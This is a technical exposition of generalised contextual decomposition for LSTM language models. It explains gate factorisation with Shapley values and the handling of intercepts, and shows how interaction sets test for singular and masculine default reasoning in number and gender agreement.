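# Contextual decomposition of LSTM language models and default reasoning in number and gender agreement

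## The model, the two tests and the question

Contextual decomposition is a method for working out how much of a neural network's output comes from a chosen word or phrase in its input. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced it for networks that label reviews as positive or negative. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, generalised it to language models, which give every word in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. They applied it to verb number and pronoun gender in English, and concluded that the model they studied defaults to singular and masculine forms unless the input gives enough evidence for plural or feminine ones.

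After "The boys near the car", a good language model gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". The plural noun "boys" may be the cause, or the model might have ranked "greet" first after almost any opening. The output is the same either way, so finding the cause requires looking inside the network.

### From words to probabilities

The model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a design Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It processes a sentence one word at a time and carries two lists of numbers from each word to the next: the cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is the part of that memory it outputs. The word at position $t$ enters as a third list of numbers, its embedding $x_t$.

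Three gates regulate the memory. A gate is a component with values between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal and so controls how much of it passes. The forget gate has this form:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

The matrices $W_f$ and $V_f$ hold learned weights for the current word and the previous hidden state, respectively. The intercept $b_f$ is a learned constant added to the sum regardless of the input. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old memory, and one near 0 erases it.

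The input gate has the same form with weights of its own, and it controls how much new content enters the memory. The new content itself is the candidate:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + V_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

Because tanh gives values between −1 and 1, the candidate can push a memory value up or down. The new cell state is what remains of the old one plus what the input gate lets in, with $\odot$ standing for multiplication element by element:

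$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The output gate then controls how much of the memory shows in the hidden state:

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

In an example with invented numbers, one element of the cell state is 0.2 before the word "boys". At "boys" the forget gate is 0.1, the input gate 0.9 and the candidate 0.8, so the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. At "near" the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate 0.1 and the candidate −0.5, so the value falls only to about 0.65. The cell state therefore still holds a trace of the plural noun after a word unrelated to grammatical number. An output gate of 0.1 would pass 0.06 to the hidden state, and one of 0.9 would pass 0.52.

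Real units can work much like this. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports two such units, one for singular subjects and one for plural, in the second layer of the model that Jumelet and colleagues studied. Their gates write the subject's number into the cell, keep later nouns from overwriting it and output it when the verb is due.

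The last step turns the hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$z_t = D h_t + b_d$$

The entries of $z_t$ are the logits, the scores of candidate words before the network turns them into probabilities. The constant $b_d$ holds the decoder intercepts, one for each word, and each intercept raises or lowers its word's logit by the same amount in every context. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over the vocabulary. That sum is the same for every word, so the ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "greet" is 1 higher than that of "greets", "greet" is about 2.7 times as probable.

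Each gate depends on the current word, the earlier words through the hidden state, and a constant. A preference for one verb form could come from the constants rather than from any word in the sentence. Because $\sigma$ and tanh combine the three sources nonlinearly, Jumelet and colleagues separate them with Shapley values, which average each source's effect over all the orders in which the sources can be added.

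### The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained the LSTM in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. It has two layers of 650 units, and the hidden state of the first layer is the input to the second. The data consisted of 90 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from Wikipedia, shuffled by sentence, with one ninth used for validation. The vocabulary contains the 50,000 most frequent words, with "greet" and "greets" as separate entries, and a single symbol replaces all other words. The network was trained to predict the next word, without labels showing which nouns are plural or which verb forms belong together.

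Gulordava and colleagues tested whether such training is enough for a network to learn grammar. On English sentences with at least three words between the two items that must agree, their best models ranked the right form first 81.0% of the time on average. They then replaced the content words at random to make grammatical nonsense, so that meaning could no longer help, and the models were still right 74.1% of the time. Always picking the more frequent of the two forms gave 65.9% on the original sentences and 42.5% on the nonsense ones.

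This is a small model from an earlier period. According to Jumelet's *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), the models of 2018 were over a thousand times smaller than ChatGPT. Most later language models are transformers, which have a different architecture. Jumelet and colleagues report similar results for a larger LSTM by Józefowicz and others, but print figures only for the smaller network.

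### Two tests

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) proposed the number-agreement test in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", but other nouns can come between the two. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb than the plural subject "keys". Linzen and colleagues call a noun that comes between subject and verb and has the opposite number to the subject an agreement attractor. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will get this sentence wrong. To test a language model, the tester gives it the words before the verb and compares the probabilities it assigns to the two verb forms. The model passes if the correct form is more probable.

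Linzen and colleagues took their sentences from Wikipedia, while Lakretz and colleagues generated theirs from templates, which let them control every noun. Their NounPP set puts a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, and has 600 sentences in each of four conditions. Each condition has a two-letter name, in which the first letter gives the number of the subject and the second gives the number of the noun in the phrase.

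| Condition | Example | Correct form ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| SS | The boy near the car greets | 99.2% |
| SP | The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% |
| PS | The boys near the car greet | 92.0% |
| PP | The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% |

The pronoun test compares "he" with "she" after a clause about two people, such as "The father likes the woman, because". Jumelet and colleagues adapted its templates from WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). In the WinoBias task, the sentence already contains the pronoun, and a system must link it to one of two people described by occupation. Zhao and colleagues used US labour statistics to classify 40 occupations as stereotypically male, such as carpenter (2% women), or stereotypically female, such as nurse (90% women).

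Jumelet and colleagues made two versions of the test. One uses words that specify a person's gender, such as "king" and "bride", and the other uses the stereotyped occupations. Each version has 500 sentences for every combination of subject and object gender (MM, MF, FM and FF).

### What accuracy leaves open

Most sentences are easy enough that a crude rule can achieve high accuracy on the number task. In the Wikipedia sample of Linzen and colleagues, 68% of subjects were singular, so always answering "singular" would be right about two times in three. They also trained a network on the task using only the common nouns of each sentence, and it erred in just 4.2% of cases.

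The four NounPP conditions rule out the simplest of these shortcuts, because a model that always ranked the plural first would score zero on SS and SP. However, accuracy in these conditions cannot show whether a correct singular prediction comes from stored information about the subject or from the network's constants. One network might store "singular" after a singular subject and "plural" after a plural subject. Another might store something only after a plural subject, with its constants supplying the singular form the rest of the time. Both could score 100% in all four conditions.

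The real model's errors also don't show which number it favours. The model does worse on SP sentences than on PS sentences, which suggests that it favours the plural. Lakretz and colleagues proposed that this may be because the English plural verb form is also the infinitive, so it is almost always the more frequent word, and a model that fell back on word frequency would favour it. But when a name replaces the second noun, accuracy is 68.9% for plural subjects ("the boys near Pat greet") and 99.3% for singular ones ("the boy near Pat greets"), which suggests that the model favours the singular.

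Pronoun predictions often have no single correct answer, so accuracy cannot be computed. For example, "The father likes the woman, because" can continue with either "he" or "she". If the model ranks "she" first, the ranking alone does not show whether the word "woman" caused it.

### Probes and attribution

One way to examine a model's internal states is to train a probe. Belinkov (2021) describes the procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers run sentences through a trained model, record its internal states, and train a separate classifier, usually a simple one, to predict some property from them. A probe therefore tests for one kind of information, which the researcher must choose in advance.

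Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict the number of the main verb from the internal states of the same LSTM. They recorded the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates in both layers while the network processed 1,000 sentences, and trained a separate probe on each of these ten components. On sentences where the model ranked the right verb first, the probe on the second layer's cell state was correct 91% of the time, averaged over word positions. Where the model ranked the wrong verb first, that probe was correct 65% of the time.

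So the states contain information about number, and it is less readable when the model errs. This doesn't show that the model's prediction depends on that information. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained separately from the model, so a successful probe establishes only a correlation. He cites work in which probes recovered a property that was of no use for the model's task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also describes probing as a measure of availability, not of causal use. Giulianelli and colleagues partly addressed this concern by using their probes to alter the network's states mid-sentence, which made its verb predictions considerably more accurate.

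Probing is also difficult to use for the question about "boys", because a probe that sorts states into singular and plural needs only a difference between the two groups. It would find one equally well whether the network marks both numbers or only the plural.

Attribution methods divide the credit for a particular prediction among the inputs. In Jumelet's example, "keys" raises the score of the correct verb in "The keys to the cabinet are" and "cabinet" lowers it. Most attribution methods measure what changes when a word is removed from the input. They need no labels for number or gender, but different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Jumelet also notes that a plausible explanation may still be wrong about what the network computed.

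Contextual decomposition is an attribution method that requires no extra training. During an ordinary run of the network, it splits every state into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part that does not. The generalised version of 2019 can also trace the intercepts instead of a phrase. Tracing them would reveal the second of the two imaginary networks, because its singular predictions come from the intercepts and not from any noun.

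### Default reasoning

A model shows default reasoning when it predicts one category unless the input gives enough evidence for the other. A model with a singular default can still get every verb right. Frequency is not enough to predict which category would be the default, because most subjects in Wikipedia are singular, while most of the verb forms a model processes look plural.

If the model has a singular default, plural subjects should contribute heavily to plural verbs, while singular verbs should get much of their score from the intercepts and from words that have no number. With only the intercepts' part of the logits, the singular form should score higher even after a plural subject. Removing the intercepts' influence should make singular predictions less accurate, while plural ones stay accurate. The same pattern with "he" in place of the singular verb would indicate a masculine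 default.

The claim would fail if singular and plural subjects contributed equally to their verbs, or if the intercepts alone favoured neither form. Equal damage to predictions of both forms after removing the intercepts would also count against it. A preference found only in the decoder intercepts would be a weaker finding, since a constant bonus for a frequent word may reflect only how often the word occurs.

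## Dividing a gate's output among its inputs

Whether the network's constants favour the singular depends on how much of each gate's output is attributed to the intercept. In "The boys near the car", a researcher might want to measure the contribution of "boys", which is then called the phrase in focus. Such a phrase can be one word or several. When the network reads "near", the sum inside the forget gate has three parts: the contribution of "boys" through the hidden state, the contribution of the other words, and the intercept. The sigmoid turns this sum into a single number, and gate factorisation divides that number into shares, one for each input. The name is loose, since the shares are added rather than multiplied.

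### Why the parts do not separate

Much of an LSTM's arithmetic is easy to divide among its inputs. Multiplying a sum by a weight matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the products, so $V_f(a + b) = V_f a + V_f b$. The sigmoid and tanh don't have this property. Suppose a tanh receives 2 from the phrase and 1 from the context. Its output is tanh(3), or 0.995, but applying tanh to each part separately gives 0.964 and 0.762, which add up to 1.726, even though tanh never exceeds 1.

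The output is hard to divide because the curve flattens. Raising the sum from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.762, from 1 to 2 by 0.202, and from 2 to 3 by only 0.031. How much an input changes the output therefore depends on what the sum already contains.

### Adding the inputs in order

One solution is to add the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. For inputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ in that order, the share of input $k$ is

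$$L'(y_k) = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} y_j\Big)$$

The shares add up exactly to the output because they form a telescoping sum. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the final output and the starting value, tanh(0), remain, and tanh(0) is zero.

According to Murdoch and colleagues, an earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam (2017) used this sum for inputs with a natural order. A gate's inputs have no natural order, because the gate adds the phrase, the context and the intercept at the same time. The order also greatly affects the shares. In the example, the phrase gets 0.964 if it goes first and 0.233 if it goes second.

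### Averaging over all orders

Murdoch and colleagues therefore take the average over orders. For two inputs there are only two orders, and the share of the first input is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]\big)$$

The first bracket is the change $y_1$ makes when it goes first, and the second is the change it makes after $y_2$. For the phrase of 2 and the context of 1, the calculation looks like this:

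| Order | Phrase | Context | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase first | 0.964 | 0.031 | 0.995 |
| Context first | 0.233 | 0.762 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.599 | 0.396 | 0.995 |

With $N$ inputs there are $N!$ orders. If $S_\pi(k)$ stands for the sum of the inputs that come before $y_k$ in order $\pi$, the general formula is

$$L(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[\tanh\big(S_\pi(k) + y_k\big) - \tanh\big(S_\pi(k)\big)\Big]$$

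The shares in each order add up to the same total, so the averaged shares do too. Equal inputs get equal shares, and an input of zero gets a share of zero. The calculation works on one element of a gate at a time.

This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games in which several players produce a result together. Here the players are the inputs to one gate, and leaving a player out means setting its input to zero. Jumelet and colleagues say the procedure calculates Shapley values, while Murdoch and colleagues say it approximates them. Averaging over all orders gives exact Shapley values for a single gate, but not for the whole network. Computing an exact Shapley value for "boys" in the final logit would require running the network with every combination of the other words present or absent, whereas contextual decomposition divides each gate's output separately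 and passes the shares on.

Murdoch and colleagues call the procedure "linearizing". Jumelet and colleagues avoid the word because the functions $L$ that produce the shares are still nonlinear. If the phrase's input doubles from 2 to 4 while the context stays at 1, its share rises only from 0.599 to 0.619. The share also depends on the context. With the phrase's input at 2 and the context at −1, the phrase's share is 1.244, the context's is −0.482, and the output is 0.762. A share can thus be larger than the output, and larger than any value tanh can take. The shares add up exactly to the output for the inputs of one run, but they have to be recalculated at the next word.

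The shares also depend on how the researcher groups the inputs. In the equations of Murdoch and colleagues, a gate can have four inputs: the current word, the earlier part of the phrase, the earlier context and the intercept. Jumelet and colleagues first add the current word to the phrase if it belongs to it, and to the context if it doesn't, which leaves three inputs. If the phrase's 2 in the example consists of two inputs of 1, and the context is also 1, all three inputs are equal and each gets a third of 0.995. The two phrase inputs then get 0.663 together, compared with 0.599 when they enter as a block. They get more because the context can come between separate inputs, and in those orders the phrase gets 0.793 in total. As a block, the phrase can only go first, which gives it 0.964, or second, which gives it 0.233.

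Three inputs can be added in six orders, but an input's contribution depends only on which others are already in the sum, not on their order. The sum can already contain neither of the other two inputs, either one alone, or both, which makes four cases. The cases with neither and with both occur in two of the six orders each, and the two cases with a single input occur in one order each. The calculation therefore needs only four differences per input, with weights of 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6.

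*diagNNose* (Jumelet, 2020) introduced an open-source library for analysing the internal activations of neural networks. Jumelet and colleagues had placed their code in an earlier version of it. According to comments in the library's code, without grouping, when every word of a sentence is a separate input, the amount of computation grows exponentially, and exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible beyond ten inputs. The library's version of contextual decomposition compares one word at a time with all the others together, which requires a separate run of the network for each word. The library can also estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

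### When either input would be enough

Averaging has its oddest effect when a gate is saturated, meaning its input is so far from zero that changing it hardly changes the output. Suppose the phrase still contributes 2 but the context contributes 5. The output is tanh(7), which rounds to 1.000. Removing the phrase reduces the output to tanh(5), a drop of about 0.0001, yet the phrase's share is 0.482, nearly half of the output.

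Almost all of that share comes from the ordering that adds the phrase first, where the phrase alone brings the output to 0.964. When the phrase is added after the context, it adds almost nothing, so the average of the two contributions is 0.482.

This division has some merit. Removing the context instead of the phrase lowers the output by only 0.036, because the phrase alone is nearly sufficient. A method that credited each input with the effect of removing it would account for only about 0.036 of an output of 1.000. Averaging over orders treats the phrase and the context as two nearly sufficient causes and splits the credit almost evenly between them.

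The drawback is that a phrase can have a large share even when the output doesn't depend on it. If "boys" has a share of 0.482 in a saturated gate, deleting the word might not change the gate's output. The share also doesn't reflect the size of the input, since the context has an input of 5 but a share of only 0.518. Contextual decomposition and experiments that delete words can therefore give different results for the same sentence even if neither contains a mistake.

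### Where the intercept goes in the order

Murdoch and colleagues used only orders in which the intercept comes first, and reported that this improved their results. Jumelet and colleagues used all orders. This choice affects the claim about defaults because it changes how much of a gate's output is attributed to the intercept.

Suppose a sigmoid gate receives 2 from the phrase, −1 from the context and 1 from the intercept. The inputs add up to 2, and the gate's output is 0.881. The two rules give these shares:

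| Rule | Phrase | Context | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 0.368 | −0.164 | 0.177 |
| Intercept first | 0.301 | −0.151 | 0.231 |

Placing the intercept first raises its share by almost a third and lowers the phrase's by almost a fifth. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, so an input added first usually changes the output more than one added later. But if the only other input is −0.5, an intercept of 1 gets 0.238 when averaged over both orders and 0.231 when it goes first, because adding it to −0.5 moves the sum across the steepest part of the curve.

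Jumelet and colleagues object that always placing the intercept first makes its contribution independent of the size of the other inputs. If the context in the example rises from −1 to 5, the gate is almost fully open regardless of the intercept. The intercept's share is still 0.231 under the intercept-first rule, but it falls to 0.090 when all orders are used.

On the other hand, the intercept is present every time the network runs, so an order that adds the phrase before the intercept measures the phrase's effect in a gate that does not exist in the trained network. Placing the intercept first avoids this, but half of the remaining orders still add the phrase to a gate that has received nothing from the other words. Both rules therefore include cases that could not occur in the network, and the choice between them depends on the question. Placing the intercept first measures what the words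 change once the intercept is in place, while averaging over all orders treats the intercept as one cause among several.

Jumelet and colleagues noticed the rule's effect only after their paper had been peer reviewed. They recalculated everything with all orders, which changed the figures but, in their judgement, not the conclusions.

### The half that belongs to no input

The shares in the table have a gap. Under either rule they add up to 0.381, while the gate's output is 0.881. The missing 0.5 is the output of a sigmoid whose input is zero:

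$$\sum_k L_\sigma(y_k) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k y_k\Big) - \sigma(0) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k y_k\Big) - 0.5$$

This problem does not arise with tanh, because tanh(0) is zero. Murdoch and colleagues write out the formula for tanh and state that the sigmoid formula follows by analogy. But their decomposition, like that of Jumelet and colleagues, sets a gate's output exactly equal to the sum of its shares, so one of the shares must include the sigmoid's value at zero, 0.5.

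Published code shows where it goes. INK Lab @ USC (2020), a research group at the University of Southern California, includes a version of the 2018 program in its own repository, under Murdoch's copyright notice. Its function for three inputs takes the phrase $a$, the context $b$ and the intercept $c$. For a sigmoid gate it calculates

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(a + c) - \sigma(c)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(a + b + c) - \sigma(b + c)]$$
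$$L(c) = \sigma(c)$$

and gives the context whatever remains. The intercept-first rule alone would give the intercept $\sigma(c) - \sigma(0)$. The program doesn't subtract $\sigma(0)$, so the 0.5 goes to the intercept.

The later diagNNose code gets the same result differently. It calculates the shares over all orders, then evaluates the function with every input set to zero and adds the result to one part, the "baseline partition". According to a comment in the code, the shares would otherwise not add up to the full output. The learned intercepts of the network's layers also go into this partition, together with the 0.5.

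For the example gate, the completed shares are as follows:

| Rule, with the 0.5 included | Phrase | Context | Intercept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders, as in diagNNose | 0.368 | −0.164 | 0.677 | 0.881 |
| Intercept first, as in Murdoch's code | 0.301 | −0.151 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

The intercept now has the largest share under both rules, with 77% of the output under one and 83% under the other. Under all orders, its lead over the phrase comes entirely from the 0.5. That 0.5 is also more than nine times the 0.054 difference that the choice of order makes.

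Most of the intercept's apparent contribution to this gate therefore does not come from anything the network learned. In Murdoch's code, a gate with an intercept of zero would still show an intercept share of at least 0.5. An intercept of −1 pushes the gate towards closing, but its share would still be positive, at 0.269. Under this convention the intercept's share can never be negative, because a sigmoid is always above zero.

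Assigning the 0.5 to the intercept is still reasonable. A gate with zero input is half open because of the network's design, not the sentence, so crediting the 0.5 to the phrase or the context would be harder to defend. But the label "intercept" can mislead, because it then covers both a learned constant and a fixed property of the sigmoid. Keeping the 0.5 as a fourth share would separate them.

This distinction matters for the evidence of a singular default. Jumelet and colleagues test the default partly by discarding everything that involves an intercept and checking which predictions get worse. If their 2019 calculations placed the 0.5 where the published programs do, the test also discarded the 0.5 that holds every gate half open, and some of the worsening may come from that. But the 0.5 cannot favour "greets" over "greet" by itself, because it is the same in every gate of every unit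 and a gate only scales the signal it multiplies. A preference for one verb form has to come from the signals, including the candidate's intercepts, which pass through tanh and have no such constant added.

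## Tracing one phrase through the LSTM

Gate factorisation divides the output of one gate at one word. To measure what "boys" contributes to "greet" in "The boys near the car greet", contextual decomposition repeats that division at every word and carries the result along. At each position it writes both of the network's states as a sum of two parts:

$$c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c \qquad h_t = \beta_t^h + \gamma_t^h$$

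The method divides each state into an inside part, β, which it attributes to the phrase in focus, and an outside part, γ, which is everything else. Choosing a different phrase changes this division but not the state itself.

### The procedure

1. Initialise β and γ. The inside parts start at zero, because the network has not read the phrase yet, and the network's starting states go into the outside parts.
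2. Read the next word. If it belongs to the phrase in focus, add its input to the inside part. Otherwise add it to the outside part.
3. Factorise the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. Each becomes a sum of three shares, which belong to the inside part, the outside part and the intercept.
4. Multiply out. Putting these sums into the update of the cell state gives 15 products.
5. Sort the products. Those in the interaction set add up to the new inside part of the cell state, and the others add up to the new outside part.
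6. Use the output gate to turn the divided cell state into a divided hidden state. Pass both parts forward to the next word and up to the next layer.
7. Stop at the last word before the verb and read off the logits. Multiplying the top layer's $\beta^h$ by the decoder matrix $D$ gives the phrase's contribution to the score of every word in the vocabulary.

Murdoch and colleagues start the network with both states at zero, so β and γ are both zero before the first word. Jumelet and colleagues first let the network read a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, then begin each test sentence from the resulting states. They report that this works better than starting from zeros. Because their starting states are nonzero, it matters whether they are assigned to β or γ.

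The second layer takes the first layer's hidden state as its input, and that state arrives already divided. With the layer number in brackets, its forget gate is

$$f_t^{(2)} = \sigma\Big(\big[W_f\,\beta_t^{h(1)} + V_f\,\beta_{t-1}^{h(2)}\big] + \big[W_f\,\gamma_t^{h(1)} + V_f\,\gamma_{t-1}^{h(2)}\big] + b_f\Big)$$

The first bracket is the inside input, the second is the outside input, and the weights are those of the second layer. The factorisation then proceeds as in the first layer.

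When "boys" is in focus, β is still zero after "The" because an input of zero gets a share of zero. The embedding of "boys" then enters on the inside and adds the first inside content to the cell. The embeddings of "near", "the" and "car" enter on the outside, so afterwards "boys" acts only through what remains of it in the two states.

### Fifteen products

Let $f^\beta$, $f^\gamma$ and $f^b$ stand for the forget gate's shares for the inside part, the outside part and the intercept, with the same notation for the input gate $i$ and the candidate $\tilde{c}$. The update of the cell state becomes

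$$c_t = (f^\beta + f^\gamma + f^b) \odot (\beta_{t-1}^c + \gamma_{t-1}^c) + (i^\beta + i^\gamma + i^b) \odot (\tilde{c}^\beta + \tilde{c}^\gamma + \tilde{c}^b)$$

The forget gate has three shares and the old memory has two parts, so multiplying them gives six products. The input gate and the candidate have three shares each, which gives nine more. Each product is a gate share times a signal, which is either old memory or new content. The table shows what happens to each of the 15 products.

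| Gate share | Old memory: β | Old memory: γ | New content: β | New content: γ | New content: intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | original | outside | original | outside | original |
| γ | added in 2019 | outside | added in 2019 | outside | outside |
| Intercept | original | outside | original | outside | added in 2019, only at words in focus |

The five products marked "original" make up the inside part in the method of 2018:

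$$\beta_t^c = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + i^\beta \odot (\tilde{c}^\beta + \tilde{c}^b) + i^b \odot \tilde{c}^\beta$$

Murdoch and colleagues use four gate inputs, which raises the number of products to 24. They keep 11 of these at a word in focus. Merging the current word into the inside part reduces the 11 to the five above.

The original rule counts a product toward the phrase if it involves the phrase and no other word. The product may also involve intercepts, because they are present regardless of the sentence. A product of two intercepts goes to the outside part because it doesn't involve the phrase. *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the same rule, under which interactions between the phrase and other words belong to the outside part, and adds that the result only approximates the phrase's effect on the output.

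This strictness suited the original purpose. Murdoch and colleagues wanted to show that the network treats "my favorite" as positive even within a review's negative phrase "used to be my favorite". So they had to keep the influence of "used to be" out of the score for "my favorite".

### Letting other words open the gates

Strict separation works less well for agreement. Suppose "near" opens the forget gate and so preserves the plural information from "boys" in the cell. The original rule moves this information to the outside part, even though it came from "boys".

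Jumelet and colleagues argue that this loses relevant information. The verb's form depends only on the subject, but when the subject's number should affect the prediction depends on the words in between. After "The boys" a verb can follow immediately. After "The boys near" the sentence needs a noun phrase first, and after "The boys near the car" a verb can follow again. Until then, the network has to keep the plural from affecting its prediction, and the later words help set the gates that do this.

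Generalised contextual decomposition (GCD) therefore adds the products of a signal from the phrase and a gate share from other words. Jumelet and colleagues write this interaction as β-γ*. The asterisk means that GCD leaves out the reverse case, in which the signal comes from another word and the gate share from the phrase. They took this distinction from 2017 work by Arras and colleagues on another attribution method, which passes credit back through signals but not into gates.

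GCD also counts the product of the two intercepts, $i^b \odot \tilde{c}^b$, towards the inside part, but only at words in focus. Without this limit, β would pick up content at "The", before the network had read "boys", and more at every later word. Jumelet and colleagues cite *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) for this rule. That paper extended contextual decomposition to image networks. In convolutional and fully connected layers, it splits each intercept between β and γ in proportion to the absolute size of the two signals. If the inside signal is 2 and the outside signal is −1, an intercept of 1.5 adds 1 to the inside part and 0.5 to the outside part. An intercept belongs to no input, so each way of assigning it is a convention.

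With both additions, the inside part of the cell state is

$$\beta_t^c = f_t \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + i_t \odot \tilde{c}^\beta + i^\beta \odot \tilde{c}^b + [t \text{ in focus}]\; i^b \odot \tilde{c}^b$$

The bracket equals 1 at words in focus and 0 elsewhere. The whole forget gate $f_t$ now multiplies the old inside memory, because all three of its shares count. This term therefore does not depend on how factorisation divides the forget gate, including where it puts the sigmoid's constant 0.5. Factorisation still affects the third and fourth terms, which contain separate shares of the input gate.

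The formula treats a phrase's interactions with other words differently from its interactions with intercepts. When "boys" helps to open the input gate, the formula assigns the product to the outside part if the content comes from "car", but to "boys" if it comes from the candidate's intercept. A singular noun could therefore get credit for singular content that the intercept supplied. A phrase gets no credit for helping to keep its own information in memory by closing the input gate to a later noun, because that effect appears only in the outside part.

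### Tracing the phrase and tracing the intercepts

Users of GCD choose which products to count, so they can use the same run of the network to answer different questions. Jumelet and colleagues report results for the interaction sets IN, ¬INTERCEPT and INTERCEPT*. IN, the set in the last formula, measures the direct contribution of a phrase such as the subject.

¬INTERCEPT traces the same phrase but drops every product that involves an intercept:

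$$\beta_t^c = (f^\beta + f^\gamma) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + (i^\beta + i^\gamma) \odot \tilde{c}^\beta$$

INTERCEPT* has no phrase in focus. Every word's embedding goes into the outside part, and the intercept-intercept product counts at every position:

$$\beta_t^c = f_t \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + i_t \odot \tilde{c}^\beta + (i^\beta + i^b) \odot \tilde{c}^b$$

Here β stands for whatever comes from the starting states and the intercepts, rather than for a phrase. The words can still influence it because they help set the gates it passes through.

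| Set | What it traces | Starting states | Products with an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN | A phrase | Outside | Counted if the phrase takes part; intercept-intercept only at words in focus |
| ¬INTERCEPT | A phrase | Outside | Never counted |
| INTERCEPT* | Starting states and intercepts | Inside | Counted if the inside part takes part; intercept-intercept at every word |

Jumelet and colleagues include the starting states in INTERCEPT* because they regard them as part of the model's built-in preferences. The states are the same for every test sentence, so they can't depend on the sentence's subject. But they come from a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker as well as from constants. If INTERCEPT* favours the singular, the preference could come from the intercepts of the gates or the candidate, or from the states the network reaches after a full stop.

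INTERCEPT* also omits the interaction $i^\gamma \odot \tilde{c}^b$, in which the candidate's intercept passes through the share of the input gate that the words supplied. The set therefore counts only some of the intercept's content when it enters the cell, although the whole forget gate acts on that content afterwards.

IN and INTERCEPT* overlap because the intercept-intercept product at "boys" counts in both, so they do not split a logit into a part from the phrase and a part from the intercept. Within one run, β and γ add up to the whole state, but the inside parts from different runs need not add up to any particular total.

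### One cell in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the interaction set matters. Take one element of the cell state at a word outside the phrase, such as "near" when "boys" is in focus. The old cell value is 1.0, of which 0.8 is inside and 0.2 is outside. The gates and the candidate have these shares:

| | β | γ | Intercept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
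| Input gate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Candidate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The new cell value is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.10, whichever set the researcher uses. The sets differ in how much of it they credit to "boys":

| Gate share × signal | Original | IN | ¬INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget β × old β | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Forget γ × old β | – | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Forget intercept × old β | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |
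| Input β × candidate β | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input γ × candidate β | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input intercept × candidate β | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Input β × candidate intercept | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Inside part | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

All three rules assign the remaining eight products, which sum to 0.32, to the outside part. These include the intercept-intercept product of 0.03, which is outside because "near" is not in focus.

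Moving from IN to ¬INTERCEPT reduces the inside part by 0.52, and 0.48 of that comes from a single product, between the forget gate's intercept and the phrase's own memory. Removing intercept products therefore removes memory of the phrase that the intercept helped retain, as well as content that the intercepts created.

The loss compounds from word to word. Suppose the forget gate has the same shares at "near", "the" and "car", and no new inside content arrives. Of the initial 0.8, IN retains 0.58 after the three words and the original rule retains 0.41. ¬INTERCEPT retains only 0.02, because it multiplies the memory by 0.3 at each word, while IN multiplies it by 0.9.

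Part of this loss may not come from the learned intercepts. If the intercept's share includes the sigmoid's 0.5, as in the published code, the forget gate's 0.6 is 0.5 from the sigmoid plus 0.1 from the learned constant, and the input gate's 0.3 is 0.5 from the sigmoid minus 0.2 from the learned constant. Dropping only the products of the learned constants would leave an inside part of 0.71, compared with 0.26 under ¬INTERCEPT.

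Two explanations would therefore fit a drop in singular accuracy under ¬INTERCEPT. The intercepts may supply singular content, or the network may store the subject's number in memory that the gates' intercepts preserve. Losing that memory could affect singular and plural unequally, since each element of the cell has its own gates. A narrower test would drop only the products in which an intercept is the signal and keep those in which it is the gate. In the example, this would reduce the inside part from 0.78 to 0.77. None of the three reported sets separates the products this way, although INTERCEPT* addresses the first explanation differently, by measuring what the constants predict without a subject.

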